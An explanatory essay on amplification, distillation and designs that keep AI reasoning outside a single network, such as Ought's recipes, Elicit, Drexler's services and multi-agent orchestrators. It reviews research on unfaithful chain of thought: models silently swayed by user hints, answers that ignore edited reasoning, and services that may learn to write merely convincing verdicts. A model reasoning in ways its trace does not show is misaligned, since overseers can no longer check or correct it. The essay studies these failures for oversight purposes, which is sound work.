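# Keeping amplified reasoning external instead of distilling it into one network

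## What are amplification and distillation, and why were they proposed together?

Amplification and distillation are two halves of a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to answer. Amplification makes a reasoner more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself or other helpers and combine their answers. Distillation trains one neural network to reproduce the answers of this slower process. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed alternating the two steps, so that each distilled network is amplified and the result is distilled again. The nonprofit research lab Ought worked mainly on amplification, at first with people in the roles that language models can now fill.

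### A question answered by a tree

In talks in spring 2018, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller explained the method starting from its basic unit, the workspace. Each workspace shows one person a question. They can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who gets a new workspace with the same options. The person who asked then combines the answers. Every workspace has a budget, which its user divides among the sub-questions, so the tree of workspaces can't grow forever.

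For example, suppose the top-level question is 37 × 24. The first person asks for 37 × 20 and 37 × 4. The person given 37 × 4 asks for 30 × 4 and 7 × 4, gets 120 and 28, and replies 148. The person given 37 × 20 replies 740. The first person adds 740 and 148 and replies 888. Nobody else knew that the original problem was 37 × 24. Anyone who doubts the result can look for the mistake in the trace, the stored record of questions, inputs and answers.

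Ought isolates workspaces deliberately, to prevent hidden state from growing over the course of a problem. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up hunches and a memory of what failed, and writes down hardly any of it. In Ought's design, a workspace receives only its question and the answers to its own sub-questions, and its user has about 15 minutes. Users bring their schooling with them, but they can pass on what they learn in that time only by writing it down. A whole novel is too long to paste into a question, so Ought also let users pass pointers, which are references to large objects that a later user can open piece by piece.

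Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, defines factored cognition as breaking learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The term also refers to the research question of how much human thinking people can break up this way. In principle, a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, that is because nobody working in short, isolated stretches could find the right way to split it.

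Ought illustrates the gain from amplification with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. This is one step of amplification, and it adds 25 hours of thought to your answer. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer adds another 2,500 hours.

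Language model calls can take the place of people in the workspaces, which makes the tree a composed system with each call as a component. EleutherAI, a research collective, tried an early version with GPT-3, a 2020 model that was bad at arithmetic, and used decomposition to help it solve toy problems that it otherwise couldn't. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a more familiar method that also puts intermediate steps into readable words. But one model writes all of it in one context, so each step has access to all the earlier ones instead of being isolated in its own workspace.

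### HCH, the tree without limits

The idealised version of the tree is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano first published the definition in January 2016, when he thought it was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

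The definition looks circular, and a reader of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ever stops. It stops if Hugh answers whatever he can and asks only about smaller pieces of the rest, but not if he forwards every question unchanged. If he doesn't break questions down this way, more than one machine can satisfy the definition, and some of them are bad. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer himself. Christiano agreed that the definition then allows a class of solutions, and thought that ruling out a bad one would take work.

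We can only guess how much even a finite tree could do. The same commenter proposed ten levels, with ten queries and one day of thought per person, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

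Christiano also described versions that people could build. In one, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting P. This will generally predict HCH less well than asking P to predict the output of the full, infinite HCH, but it is easier to implement because the human only consults P. The result can't be more capable than P.

### Why train a network on the tree?

The number of workspaces in a tree grows exponentially with each round. Even if each person has only two helpers, and each helper has two more, the tree holds 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 workspaces after n rounds. That is three after one round, 2,047 after ten and about 2.1 million after twenty. At 15 minutes per workspace, the twenty-round tree needs about sixty years of continuous work to answer one question.

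Automating individual workspaces doesn't fix this. Stuhlmüller pointed out that if a task needs exponentially many actions, it stays out of reach even when software handles 90% of them. If each workspace creates two more, a tenfold reduction in the remaining work allows little more than three extra rounds. Software has to replace entire subtrees, and distillation is a way to do that.

The word "distillation" comes from an older technique for shrinking models, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Quanta Magazine gives the example of a teacher that assigns an image a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat and 0.5% a car. Those numbers carry more information than the label "dog" because they show that dogs resemble cats far more than they resemble cars. In Christiano's scheme, the teacher is a person working with several copies of the current network.

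Suppose that in the first round a person answers questions with two human helpers, and engineers train a network on the questions and final answers. In the second round, the person consults two copies of that network. Each copy stands in for a tree of three workspaces, so the person's answer should resemble that of a tree of seven. The engineers train a new network on those answers, and the next round imitates a tree of fifteen. The imitated tree roughly doubles in size each round, but each training answer still takes only one person and two network calls. This works only to the extent that each network copies its teacher well, which is a large assumption.

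*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the scheme using one operator, Amp(M), which is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. M is then repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). Because H uses M to produce the answers that M learns to imitate, those answers improve as M does.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a working training loop. An expert H receives a question Q, asks the current network X a fixed number of sub-questions, one after another, and then writes an answer A. Another model, H′, learns from the full transcripts to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so that it can produce many more examples than the expert has time for. X learns only from pairs of Q and A.

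The reasoning is lost at this stage because X never receives the steps that H′ learns from. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training". They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and X is free to find a holistic shortcut.

Stuhlmüller was content for a tree to use an enormous amount of computation as long as every step made sense. For example, it could update a probability distribution on new evidence by listing every possible outcome, removing those that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the rest. This is more or less the textbook definition, but it is hopelessly slow with many variables. He didn't mind, because nobody would run the tree directly. A network that needed much less computation would approximate its results. In later notes on what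 he would change about the talk, he explained that the network copies the tree's input-output behaviour, not its individual reasoning steps. It couldn't be trained on all the steps either, since the tree was likely to be exponentially large and so had to remain implicit.

The tree is useful for questions that nobody can answer unaided, because there are no good answers to collect. For questions that experts can answer, it seems unnecessary, at least if the aim is only to produce training pairs. The network learns only from top-level questions and answers, and a few experts thinking in the ordinary way could supply those more efficiently. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented the method as a way for people to specify a goal "beyond human scale" by demonstrating how to split a task into simpler ones, without supplying labelled answers or a reward function.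 AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, had already improved by alternating between search and imitation, but the rules of Go determined who had won. Christiano wanted the same kind of improvement where no such rule exists.

Amplification and distillation each supply something the other needs. Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, which amplification keeps producing. Amplification in turn needs helpers that use little enough compute to be consulted many times, and distillation produces them.

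### Which half saves the computation?

In the usual summary, amplification adds capability and distillation saves computation, but some readers of the scheme thought that amplification also saves computation. Engineers could in principle skip amplification and train a network to imitate the unamplified human directly, but they would need an enormous number of examples. Instead of only collecting more examples, they can also have a stronger system produce better ones. Alternating between the two should take less computation than relying on quantity alone.

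Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph or repeatedly applying a scrambling rule (a permutation of up to 64 items). Applying the rule 2k times, for example, can be broken down into applying it k times and then applying it k times to the result. A network that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of them. With amplification, the network learned almost as fast, and the expert had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decomposition steps, depending on the task. This greatly reduced the expert's work, but training took about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X first had to generate the answers that X would learn from.

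The "expert" in these experiments was also a hand-written algorithm that always split the problem correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The disagreement mostly goes away once people specify whether they mean saving the expert's time or saving computation. Amplification can greatly reduce the expert time needed during training, but only distillation lets the trained system answer users' questions with little computation.

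### Judging the process or judging the outcome

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) later placed these ideas on a wider scale that separates systems by what their designers optimise. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust the parts according to how well the whole performs. In a process-based system, they judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do at that point. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates the process-based approach. Engineers had no record of similar earlier telescopes to go by, but they expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and its modules.

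A system can have separate parts without being process-based. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game world changes. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward and stay consistent with one another, a practice known as end-to-end training. That training only requires the "world model" to help predict good moves, not to track the world in a way that a person could read.

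Most practical designs will probably fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based training. In a more process-based system for answering questions from the web, developers train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise them, each on human demonstrations or feedback for that job. The system becomes more outcome-based if it instead learns whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers, as WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, did.

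A distilled tree is hard to place on this scale. Its training target comes from a process that people can inspect, not from a measure of real-world success. But training favours whatever weights reproduce the answers, and Ought grants that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. The placement also depends heavily on how much developers distil at once. In one of Ought's examples, a search engine, they distil the module for each sub-question into its own small network and leave the overall procedure in place, which preserves the boundaries between steps and the messages that cross them. Christiano's scheme removes those boundaries because it distils the whole tree.

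Developers can instead stop before that last step and keep the tree, running it with model calls for each question, storing the trace and paying for every call. In 2018, when each workspace still needed a person, this was hardly practical for anything large. By September 2022 Ought was publishing a software library for writing and debugging programs made of many language model calls. Such a tree has to fit a budget, so its designer can't use the exponentially wasteful procedures that Stuhlmüller could allow himself and has to find decompositions that are cheap enough to run.

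## What does a system that keeps its reasoning external look like?

A decomposition that is practical to run can be quite short. In April 2022, Ought wrote one out for the question "Will iron supplements help me or hurt me?" A developer could answer it with a fixed program, a set of specialised services, or a model that divides up the work as it goes. All three write steps as text outside any single network, but they differ a lot in who or what chooses the steps and how much of the work a reader can find afterwards.

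### A fixed program

Ought's process first clarifies what kind of iron the question is about, what benefits the person hopes for, and how they will decide. It then searches for candidate papers and keeps only those that pass three checks. Each paper must address this question or a closely related one, in people similar to the person asking. It must be a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials. Its risk of bias must be acceptable, with no glaring criticism of the methods. If any papers remain, the process ends with a summary that accounts for their evidence. If none do, it relaxes the question and searches again. Ought conceded that this was "far from a great process".

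In its primer on factored cognition, Ought uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes this kind of breakdown. A recipe can be ordinary code that calls a language model wherever a step needs judgement. If the search returns 40 papers and each paper gets three checks, the program makes 120 calls, each of which needs only one paper and one check. The designer sets the order of the steps before anyone asks about iron. Every answer passes through the program before the next step, so the program can save them all. Someone who wonders why a well-known trial is missing from the summary can then look up which check it failed.

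Developers can train the parts without knowing whether the final advice was right. They can collect examples of people judging risk of bias well, use them to train or prompt one component, and do the same for the other checks. End-to-end training would need a score for the final advice. Scoring advice about iron could mean following people for months and estimating how they would have felt without the tablets. Ought also had much longer-term questions in mind, such as the effects of vaccines over decades, and judged that outcome data for these would be somewhere between expensive and impossible to gather.

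A recipe is limited to what its designer thought of. If five of the 40 papers describe the same group of patients, none of the 120 checks can reveal it, because each check covers only one paper. The designer could add a step that compares patient groups, but would first have to think of the problem. Ought expected systems to scale better if they split tasks themselves, reasoning that deciding how to split a task is just another sub-task.

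### What Elicit kept

Ought's product Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, is the closest thing to a commercial trial of the recipe idea. A company of the same name now runs it. Elicit's Systematic Review workflow, which the company updated in May 2026, has four stages: search, screening, extraction and synthesis.

Someone with the iron question would start with keyword searches of databases such as PubMed, and could add a semantic search, which matches papers by meaning instead of exact words. Elicit records these searches. Screening models then compare titles, abstracts and full texts with the inclusion criteria, and save a reason and a supporting quote for each decision. Extraction models collect details from the included papers, such as who took part and what they received, and link every value to the passage, table or figure it came from. The last stage produces a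 report on up to 200 papers, although the earlier stages can handle 40,000. Elicit also sells a quicker version called Reports, which runs these steps automatically but lets users inspect and edit each one.

Apart from the scale, this is close to Ought's iron recipe. Much of the decomposition comes from medicine. PRISMA 2020, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, already calls for reviewers to document their searches and exclusions. Elicit argues that nobody can add this documentation to a finished answer, because it has to be part of the process that produced the answer. That is partly a sales pitch against general chatbots, but the point seems right. If a model explains why it excluded a paper only after writing its answer, the explanation may not be the actual reason the paper is missing.

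Scoring each stage separately also shows where the system loses relevant studies, which a score for the final report alone wouldn't. In Elicit's tests, a single semantic search found 95% of the studies included in 888 medical reviews published by Cochrane. Abstract screening kept 97% of the relevant papers, and full-text screening kept 99.5%. If the misses are independent, multiplying these rates suggests that about 92% of relevant studies would reach extraction. The search appears to lose more of them than either round of screening.

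This workflow keeps a fair amount of the original method, including limited jobs, stored intermediate answers and separate models for screening and extraction. Elicit still traces the design to process supervision, meaning feedback on individual steps, and to factored verification. However, Systematic Review takes every topic through the same four stages and no longer has the recursion that largely made Ought's tree a general method.

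Some of it came back in December 2025, when Elicit launched a Research Agent, arguing that systematic reviews aren't sufficient for all research. Someone comparing products, for instance, may need regulatory filings and press releases. Elicit says the agent may first ask clarifying questions, then writes a plan for the particular question and carries it out. If the question splits into independent pieces, the agent can run up to ten sub-agents at once, each in its own session. At the highest effort setting, it can detect that several publications report on the same participants, which the 120 isolated checks would miss.

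In the agent, the model now writes its own plan, with the designer's recipe as guidance. Elicit says the harness, the software around the model, is trained to avoid reasoning mistakes and has "process verification". Users can follow the reasoning as it happens. Elicit still recommends the older workflows for questions that academic papers and a standard review structure can answer.

### Drexler's services

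Ought divides one question into parts, whereas Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts with separate systems that each do one thing and that developers join together. The report, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues against picturing advanced AI as a single all-purpose agent. Drexler points out that developers normally build systems by combining components, so they don't have to impose structure by dividing up a whole, as the single-agent picture suggests. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has components for vision, planning and speech recognition because engineers put them there.

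Drexler called the resulting model comprehensive AI services. General capability comes from a growing pool of services, each with a bounded task, and the pool can develop new services. His most detailed example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns their wishes into an informal description, and another turns that into a technical specification. The core of the system then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. A shared library stores designs for reuse.

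Drexler similarly treated biomedical research as a field of many different tasks that different systems could automate and coordinate. In the iron supplement example, which isn't his, a conversational service might pass the question to one that searches the literature, and others might then appraise the trials and combine their statistics. Developers would have built these services for thousands of other questions as well. The developers decide what each service is for, and a coordinating service, itself part of the pool, can choose which ones to use.

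The appraisal service would receive a trial and perhaps a list of criteria, though it might also draw on a great deal of background knowledge. Operators could store whatever the services pass to one another, but they would have no comparable record of what happens inside each service. Drexler accepted this. He expected developers to train individual services end to end, often by reinforcement learning, which tends to produce black boxes. In his view, a system can still be transparent in its functions if people know what each opaque part is for.

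He doubted that end-to-end training would work for the whole system, because it was hard to see what single objective could teach both witty conversation and skilful driving. Training for one application can also miss things that are rare there but common elsewhere. For example, children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car would do better to draw on a component that had learned about people more broadly.

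This part of the forecast now looks wrong, at least in expecting different competences to need separate systems. One large language model can now converse, write code and appraise a clinical trial. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler accounted for such models by separating roles from the systems that fill them. The work is still divided into roles, but the same powerful model could in principle fill them all.

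In an open agency, generative models propose a variety of plans, other models criticise and compare them, and task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. For the iron question, one proposal might be a month of tablets, another a blood test first, and another a change of diet. Critics would compare them on the evidence, and if the person chose the blood test, an agent would book it. Most proposals are discarded, which is normal for generative models, but each has to exist as a description that another component can act on, rather than only as a pattern of activations inside the planner. Drexler regarded poorly explained plans as good candidates for rejection. *Role Architectures* extends the idea to language models and recommends giving them episodic tasks to keep them focused and predictable.

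Ought placed Drexler's services between process-based and outcome-based systems because they resemble each at a different scale. At the large scale, the services have clearly defined roles, which people can justify before seeing how the advice about iron turns out. At the small scale, developers optimise each service for whatever results they can measure. Suppose they train the appraisal service on whether users accept its verdicts. It still judges trials and passes readable verdicts to the next service, but it may have learned to write verdicts that merely sound convincing. Drexler warned that competition for market share could produce perversely seductive behaviour.

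MuZero, the game-playing program, lies further towards the outcome end. Its networks are trained jointly, and they are less likely to keep clear roles than services that developers train separately for many uses. Ought's recipes also call neural networks, which are partly outcome-based, so its approach differs from Drexler's largely in how much computation happens out of sight, which Ought wanted to limit. A call that checks one paper for bias hides much less computation than a service that carries out a whole literature review.

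### A model that hands out the work

Elicit's Research Agent follows a pattern that became popular in 2025, in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a question and gives the pieces to worker agents. Anthropic described its own version, Claude Research, that year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had been sceptical of such systems because he thought a single careful prompt to a good model could usually achieve the same result, but he wrote that Anthropic's description had changed his mind.

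An OpenAI guide for developers describes a similar system, which is a beta feature of GPT-6.2 and some earlier models. If a developer sent it the iron question, the first instance of the model, called the root agent, would decide whether and how to divide the work. It might assign one subagent to trials in people with anaemia, one to people who are tired but have normal blood counts, and one to side effects, but it might choose differently on another run. Subagents can also create subagents. OpenAI recommends allowing three to be active at a time but sets no fixed limit on how many there are in total or how many levels deep they go.

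This resembles Ought's 2018 tree, in which each person decided on the spot what to ask, more than Elicit's fixed workflow does. But the workers are less isolated than Ought's. OpenAI's root agent can send a running subagent more information, give it a follow-up task or interrupt it. The root agent also sets how much of the earlier conversation a new subagent inherits, and in OpenAI's sample record the setting is "all". OpenAI presents separate contexts as an advantage because they keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with one another, but here the model controls how separate they are.

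All the agents in a run share one model and one set of tools. A subagent that evaluates trials and one that looks for side effects differ only in their instructions and context, so developers have no separate screening model to train or test. The guide covers how to use the system but not how OpenAI trained the model to delegate. If OpenAI rewarded whole teams for success, the system belongs towards the outcome-based end of Ought's scale, no matter how many contexts it uses.

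Developers can also read less of the record than one might expect with so many separate agents. They receive a log of which agent created, messaged or waited for which, and of every call to the developer's own tools. OpenAI's sample code also prints text that subagents produce as they work. But OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, including the task that the root agent sets for each subagent, and doesn't provide summaries of the model's reasoning in this mode. A developer can therefore store and replay the exchange about iron without being able to read the sub-questions, which are the main part of a trace in Ought's sense. The architecture doesn't require this secrecy, since Elicit lets users open each sub-agent's session and look at its work.

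OpenAI advises developers to use a single agent if they need a deterministic execution graph (the same steps in the same order every time). Other people should be able to repeat the procedure of a systematic review, which is a good reason to keep the program fixed.

### How much of the reasoning is outside?

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of running language models and expresses each as a formula. The formulas help to order these designs from the least external reasoning to the most.

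Let x be the question about iron and y the answer. In the simplest case, the model draws y from p(y | x), the probability of each possible answer given the question, and the reader sees only the answer. With chain of thought, the model first writes reasoning z, drawn from p(z | x), and then an answer drawn from p(y | x, z). The reader can now see z too. But the model works in one context, so what it picked up from the first paper can affect how it treats the fortieth. The text may not show this influence, because later words also depend on the network's internal activations at earlier positions.

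In a system with several components, message number k is mₖ = gₖ(x, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁), where gₖ specifies which component writes the message and which earlier messages it receives. A final function h turns the question and all the messages into y. Plan-and-execute, one of the workflows Li and colleagues define, has only two components. A planner writes a plan from the question, and an executor answers from the question and the plan. If each component has its own context, activations don't carry over from one to the next, so the component reading the anaemia trials can contribute to the final answer only through a message.

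An orchestrator and a fixed program differ mainly in where g comes from. In an orchestrator, a model works out g during the run. The plan is external once the model has written it down, but the choice between plans happens inside the network. In a fixed program, g is external code that anyone with access can read before the first question arrives, and a question about vitamin D would go through the same steps as one about iron. Drexler's services fall between the two, because developers fix the roles in advance while a coordinating service may choose among them.

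Being further along this order doesn't make a system better at answering questions. Li and colleagues tested several workflows with a seven-billion-parameter model and found that more structure didn't consistently improve its reasoning. Being further along doesn't guarantee legibility either. OpenAI's multi-agent system comes after chain of thought in the order, but because of the encryption, a developer may be able to read less of it than of an ordinary chain of thought.

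The order also depends on the components being roughly similar in size. A designer could write a fixed program with two calls, one to search for papers and one to read all 40 and give advice. The plan would be completely external, but nearly all the reasoning about iron would still happen inside the second call.

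## What does external reasoning let people see and correct?

If one call does nearly all the thinking, as in that two-call program, a stored trace isn't very useful. Tamera Lanham, an engineer turned AI safety researcher, faced a similar problem in *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022), which proposed making language models reason in text so that people could check the reasoning as well as the answer. This only works if the text is the model's real reasoning. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought was making a similar bet, and that the reasoning should be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion.

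### Readable, complete and causal

Suppose a model recommends iron tablets and adds a readable paragraph about the quality of the trials. The paragraph is incomplete if it omits that the person's obvious wish to take the tablets also influenced the recommendation. If the model would have recommended the tablets whatever the paragraph contained, the paragraph didn't cause the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that readable rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

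Stuhlmüller argued that separate contexts help enforce completeness and causal responsibility. If a component receives only one paper and one check, the person's wishes can't influence it, and the rest of the system receives only its stored verdict. He expected this approach to scale to harder tasks than a single growing chain of thought could. Ought also ruled out optimising the reasoning end to end, an option Lanham's proposal left open.

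An appendix to *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the condition that separate contexts must meet to guarantee that the recorded reasoning caused the answer. One call must write the reasoning, and another must solve the task from it without any other information that would let it solve the task directly. Few practical systems meet this condition. For example, a component that receives 40 verdicts and the original question about iron can ignore the verdicts and answer from what it learned in training.

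Traces are also incomplete, because each component is still an opaque network. A trace can include the verdict that a trial has a low risk of bias, but not the activations that produced the verdict. Ought's limits on hidden computation reduce this problem, because a component with little computation or little unreadable memory has less room for extensive hidden knowledge. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes network designs that push more of the reasoning into text.

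A model's explanations may be less reliable on small tasks, though. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families by adding hints to questions. The models unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. Decomposition makes steps easier, so a component's explanation of its own step may be least reliable in the systems Ought wanted. A reader is better off comparing the component's verdict with the paper it assessed, which is quick when the component had only one paper and one check.

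### One context or several?

The main experiment on separate contexts comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It tested one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The questions came equally from four datasets, covering topics such as elementary science and common misconceptions.

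One question was whether Scooby Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain of thought, the model reasoned freely and then answered. With decomposition in one context, it wrote and answered sub-questions, such as how big a Great Dane is, in a single text. With decomposition in separate contexts, it first listed sub-questions, then answered them in fresh calls that didn't include the original question. It inserted those answers into any sub-questions that depended on them, and repeated this until it had enough information. In a final call, the model was given the original question and the list of answers, and it picked an option.

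| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance on the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

For the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from the steps up to that point. If one step is enough for the model to reach the answer it gave with the full reasoning, it probably didn't need the later steps. The researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer at each cutoff, and the score is the area between that curve and 100%.

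For the mistake test, the model inserted an error into one step and rewrote everything after it, and the researchers checked whether the final answer changed. Truncation and added mistakes both test whether the recorded reasoning causes the answer, and separate contexts did best on both. The mistake test is harder to interpret than it looks, because a model that notices the error while rewriting its chain of thought can recover, which is sensible but counts as ignoring the reasoning. The 33.6% result also shows a drawback, which is that a single bad step can often spoil the answer.

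The suggestion test is closer to a test of completeness. The user said a wrong option was probably correct, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention this in its reasoning. Any accuracy lost was therefore due to an influence missing from the record. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with chain of thought and by 9.2 with separate contexts. Separate contexts were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought on ordinary questions, but 7.9 points more accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. This fits Stuhlmüller's explanation, because the suggestion isn't included in the call that looks up the size of a pouch. The remaining loss presumably comes from the calls that write the sub-questions and pick the answer. Another bias, making "A" the right answer in every example given to the model, had little effect on any of the three methods.

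Decomposition in one context did much better than chain of thought on the added-mistakes test but worse on the test involving the user's suggestion. The researchers averaged the tests into one faithfulness score, which placed decomposition in one context between the other two methods. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training models to do better on the added-mistakes test didn't consistently improve their results on truncation. That is a reason to distrust such averages, and it seems safer to treat the tests as measuring different things.

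Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on current models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites the original comparison as the evidence that decomposition improves faithfulness. It also describes later work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts when a user favoured an answer. Chain of thought might therefore do better in the comparison today, although less of newer models' reasoning may be readable.

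### Does correcting a step correct the answer?

People who can read a trace will want to fix mistakes in it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer changes to match such a fix. They used 12 open models and four sets of tasks in which an exact rule determines the result from the intermediate steps. In one set, the model grades a chemistry answer against six to eight true-or-false criteria, each worth a set number of points, then totals the points. If someone changes a criterion from true to false, only one new total is correct.

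The models' answers mostly matched their intermediate work until someone edited that work. On a fact-checking task, their verdicts matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both before and after an edit only 49% of the time. On a task that involved tracing a short computer program, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74% to 16%. It still had access to the program, and apparently worked out the output directly instead of using the edited trace. The models were also better at following edits that introduced an error than edits that corrected one, the opposite of what a supervisor would want.

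Telling a model to treat edited reasoning steps as the ultimate truth didn't reliably help. Training it to follow edits worked better on some tasks, but on fact-checking, this training raised one model's accuracy from 63% to 92% while its score for following edits fell from 31% to 29%. *RFEval* (2026) similarly found that accuracy didn't reliably indicate whether a model's stated reasoning determined its answer.

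The gap nearly disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the model pass its checklist to an ordinary program, which applied the rule and returned the verdict in the model's place. On fact-checking, the gap fell to three percentage points or less for every model they tested this way. The setup partly guarantees this result, since the model only has to copy the edited checklist correctly. But it also shows how Ought's causal condition works in practice. The program has only the recorded steps to work from, so the answer depends on them.

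So in a recipe like Ought's, it matters a lot where a correction goes. Suppose a reader notices that one of the 40 iron papers isn't a randomised trial and changes that verdict. If the component that writes the summary still has all 40 papers, it may still use the excluded one. The correction is much more likely to work if ordinary code removes the paper before the summary step, though the model may have memorised the paper in training. Most advice also has no exact rule for getting from the evidence to a recommendation, so some model has to make a judgement at the end.

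### Finding the faulty component

Developers can also use a trace to repair the system so that it doesn't repeat a mistake. Reppert and colleagues, at Ought, tried this on tasks from Elicit. They started with a simple decomposition, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, and read the traces of the failures. They then repaired the component that had gone wrong and ran the system again.

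The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) is a trace viewer for inspecting external reasoning. It records the function calls in a program, including every prompt, input and output. Users can open the calls as a tree, in the order they ran, or compare all calls to one function in a table. ICE can handle runs with thousands of model calls.

One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. In the starting system, a ranking model picked one paragraph from the paper and a language model answered from it. The system misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo, and in ten of them the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of it. The language model could hardly have done better with those paragraphs, so the developers mainly had to fix how the system chose paragraphs. They had it check every paragraph and combine the results, which raised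 classification accuracy from 71% to 98%. For descriptions, they gave the model several relevant paragraphs instead of one, and accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, though the test had only 20 cases, so this means 13 correct descriptions instead of five.

Another task was to find out how well participants had stuck to their treatment. The starting system was 53% accurate on 135 answers. In 51 cases it missed information that was in the paper, always because it had picked the wrong paragraph. A better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%, and adding examples of expert answers raised it to 70%. But when the developers added a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. A trace can show where the fault is, but developers still have to experiment to find a fix.

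The repairs also helped outside medicine. The developers replaced the examples with ones from Qasper, a dataset of questions about language-processing papers, but otherwise reused the procedure. On 100 Qasper questions, the repaired procedure scored 69%, compared with 38% for the starting system.

These figures compare longer decompositions with a short one, not with a strong single model. On the placebo task, the developers also put as much of the paper as possible into one prompt, which got 30% of the descriptions right. But the model could handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments), including its answer, so long papers didn't fit. Current models can read a whole paper at once. A plain keyword search reached 94% on classification, almost as good as the full decomposition, but got only 10% of the descriptions right.

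The study is weaker evidence about safety. The developers always had the correct answers, so they knew which traces to open. The faults they found were ordinary ones, such as missing a paragraph, and nothing in the system was trying to hide them. People who supervise a more capable system may not know which answers are wrong, and its mistakes may look convincing.

Still, the traces showed a fault that final scores would not have shown. In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the placebo came in identical bottles, but one component concluded that participants could tell which they had received. The system gave the right answer anyway because another part had found a paragraph describing the placebo. The same fault appeared in other traces, and the branch with the fault contributed almost nothing to the improvement.

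### Who would read it all?

An open record isn't much of a safeguard if nobody has time to read it. The iron recipe's 120 checks would take a few hours to read. If the system instead examined 100 paragraphs in each of 40 papers, the trace would have 4,000 steps and would take about 67 hours to read at one minute per step.

A reader who knows the final answer is wrong can find a mistake without reading every workspace. They check the two sub-answers at the top, move to one that is wrong, check its two sub-answers, and so on. If both sub-answers are right, the mistake is in how that workspace combined them. In the twenty-round tree from earlier, which has 2.1 million workspaces, this takes at most 40 checks, provided that the reader can judge each sub-answer on its own.

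When readers don't already know that an answer is wrong, they can check a random sample of the steps. If 40 of the 4,000 steps are faulty, 100 random checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only one step is faulty, the chance is 2.5%. Sampling works reasonably well for finding components that often make errors, but it will probably miss a single faulty step, even one that matters a great deal.

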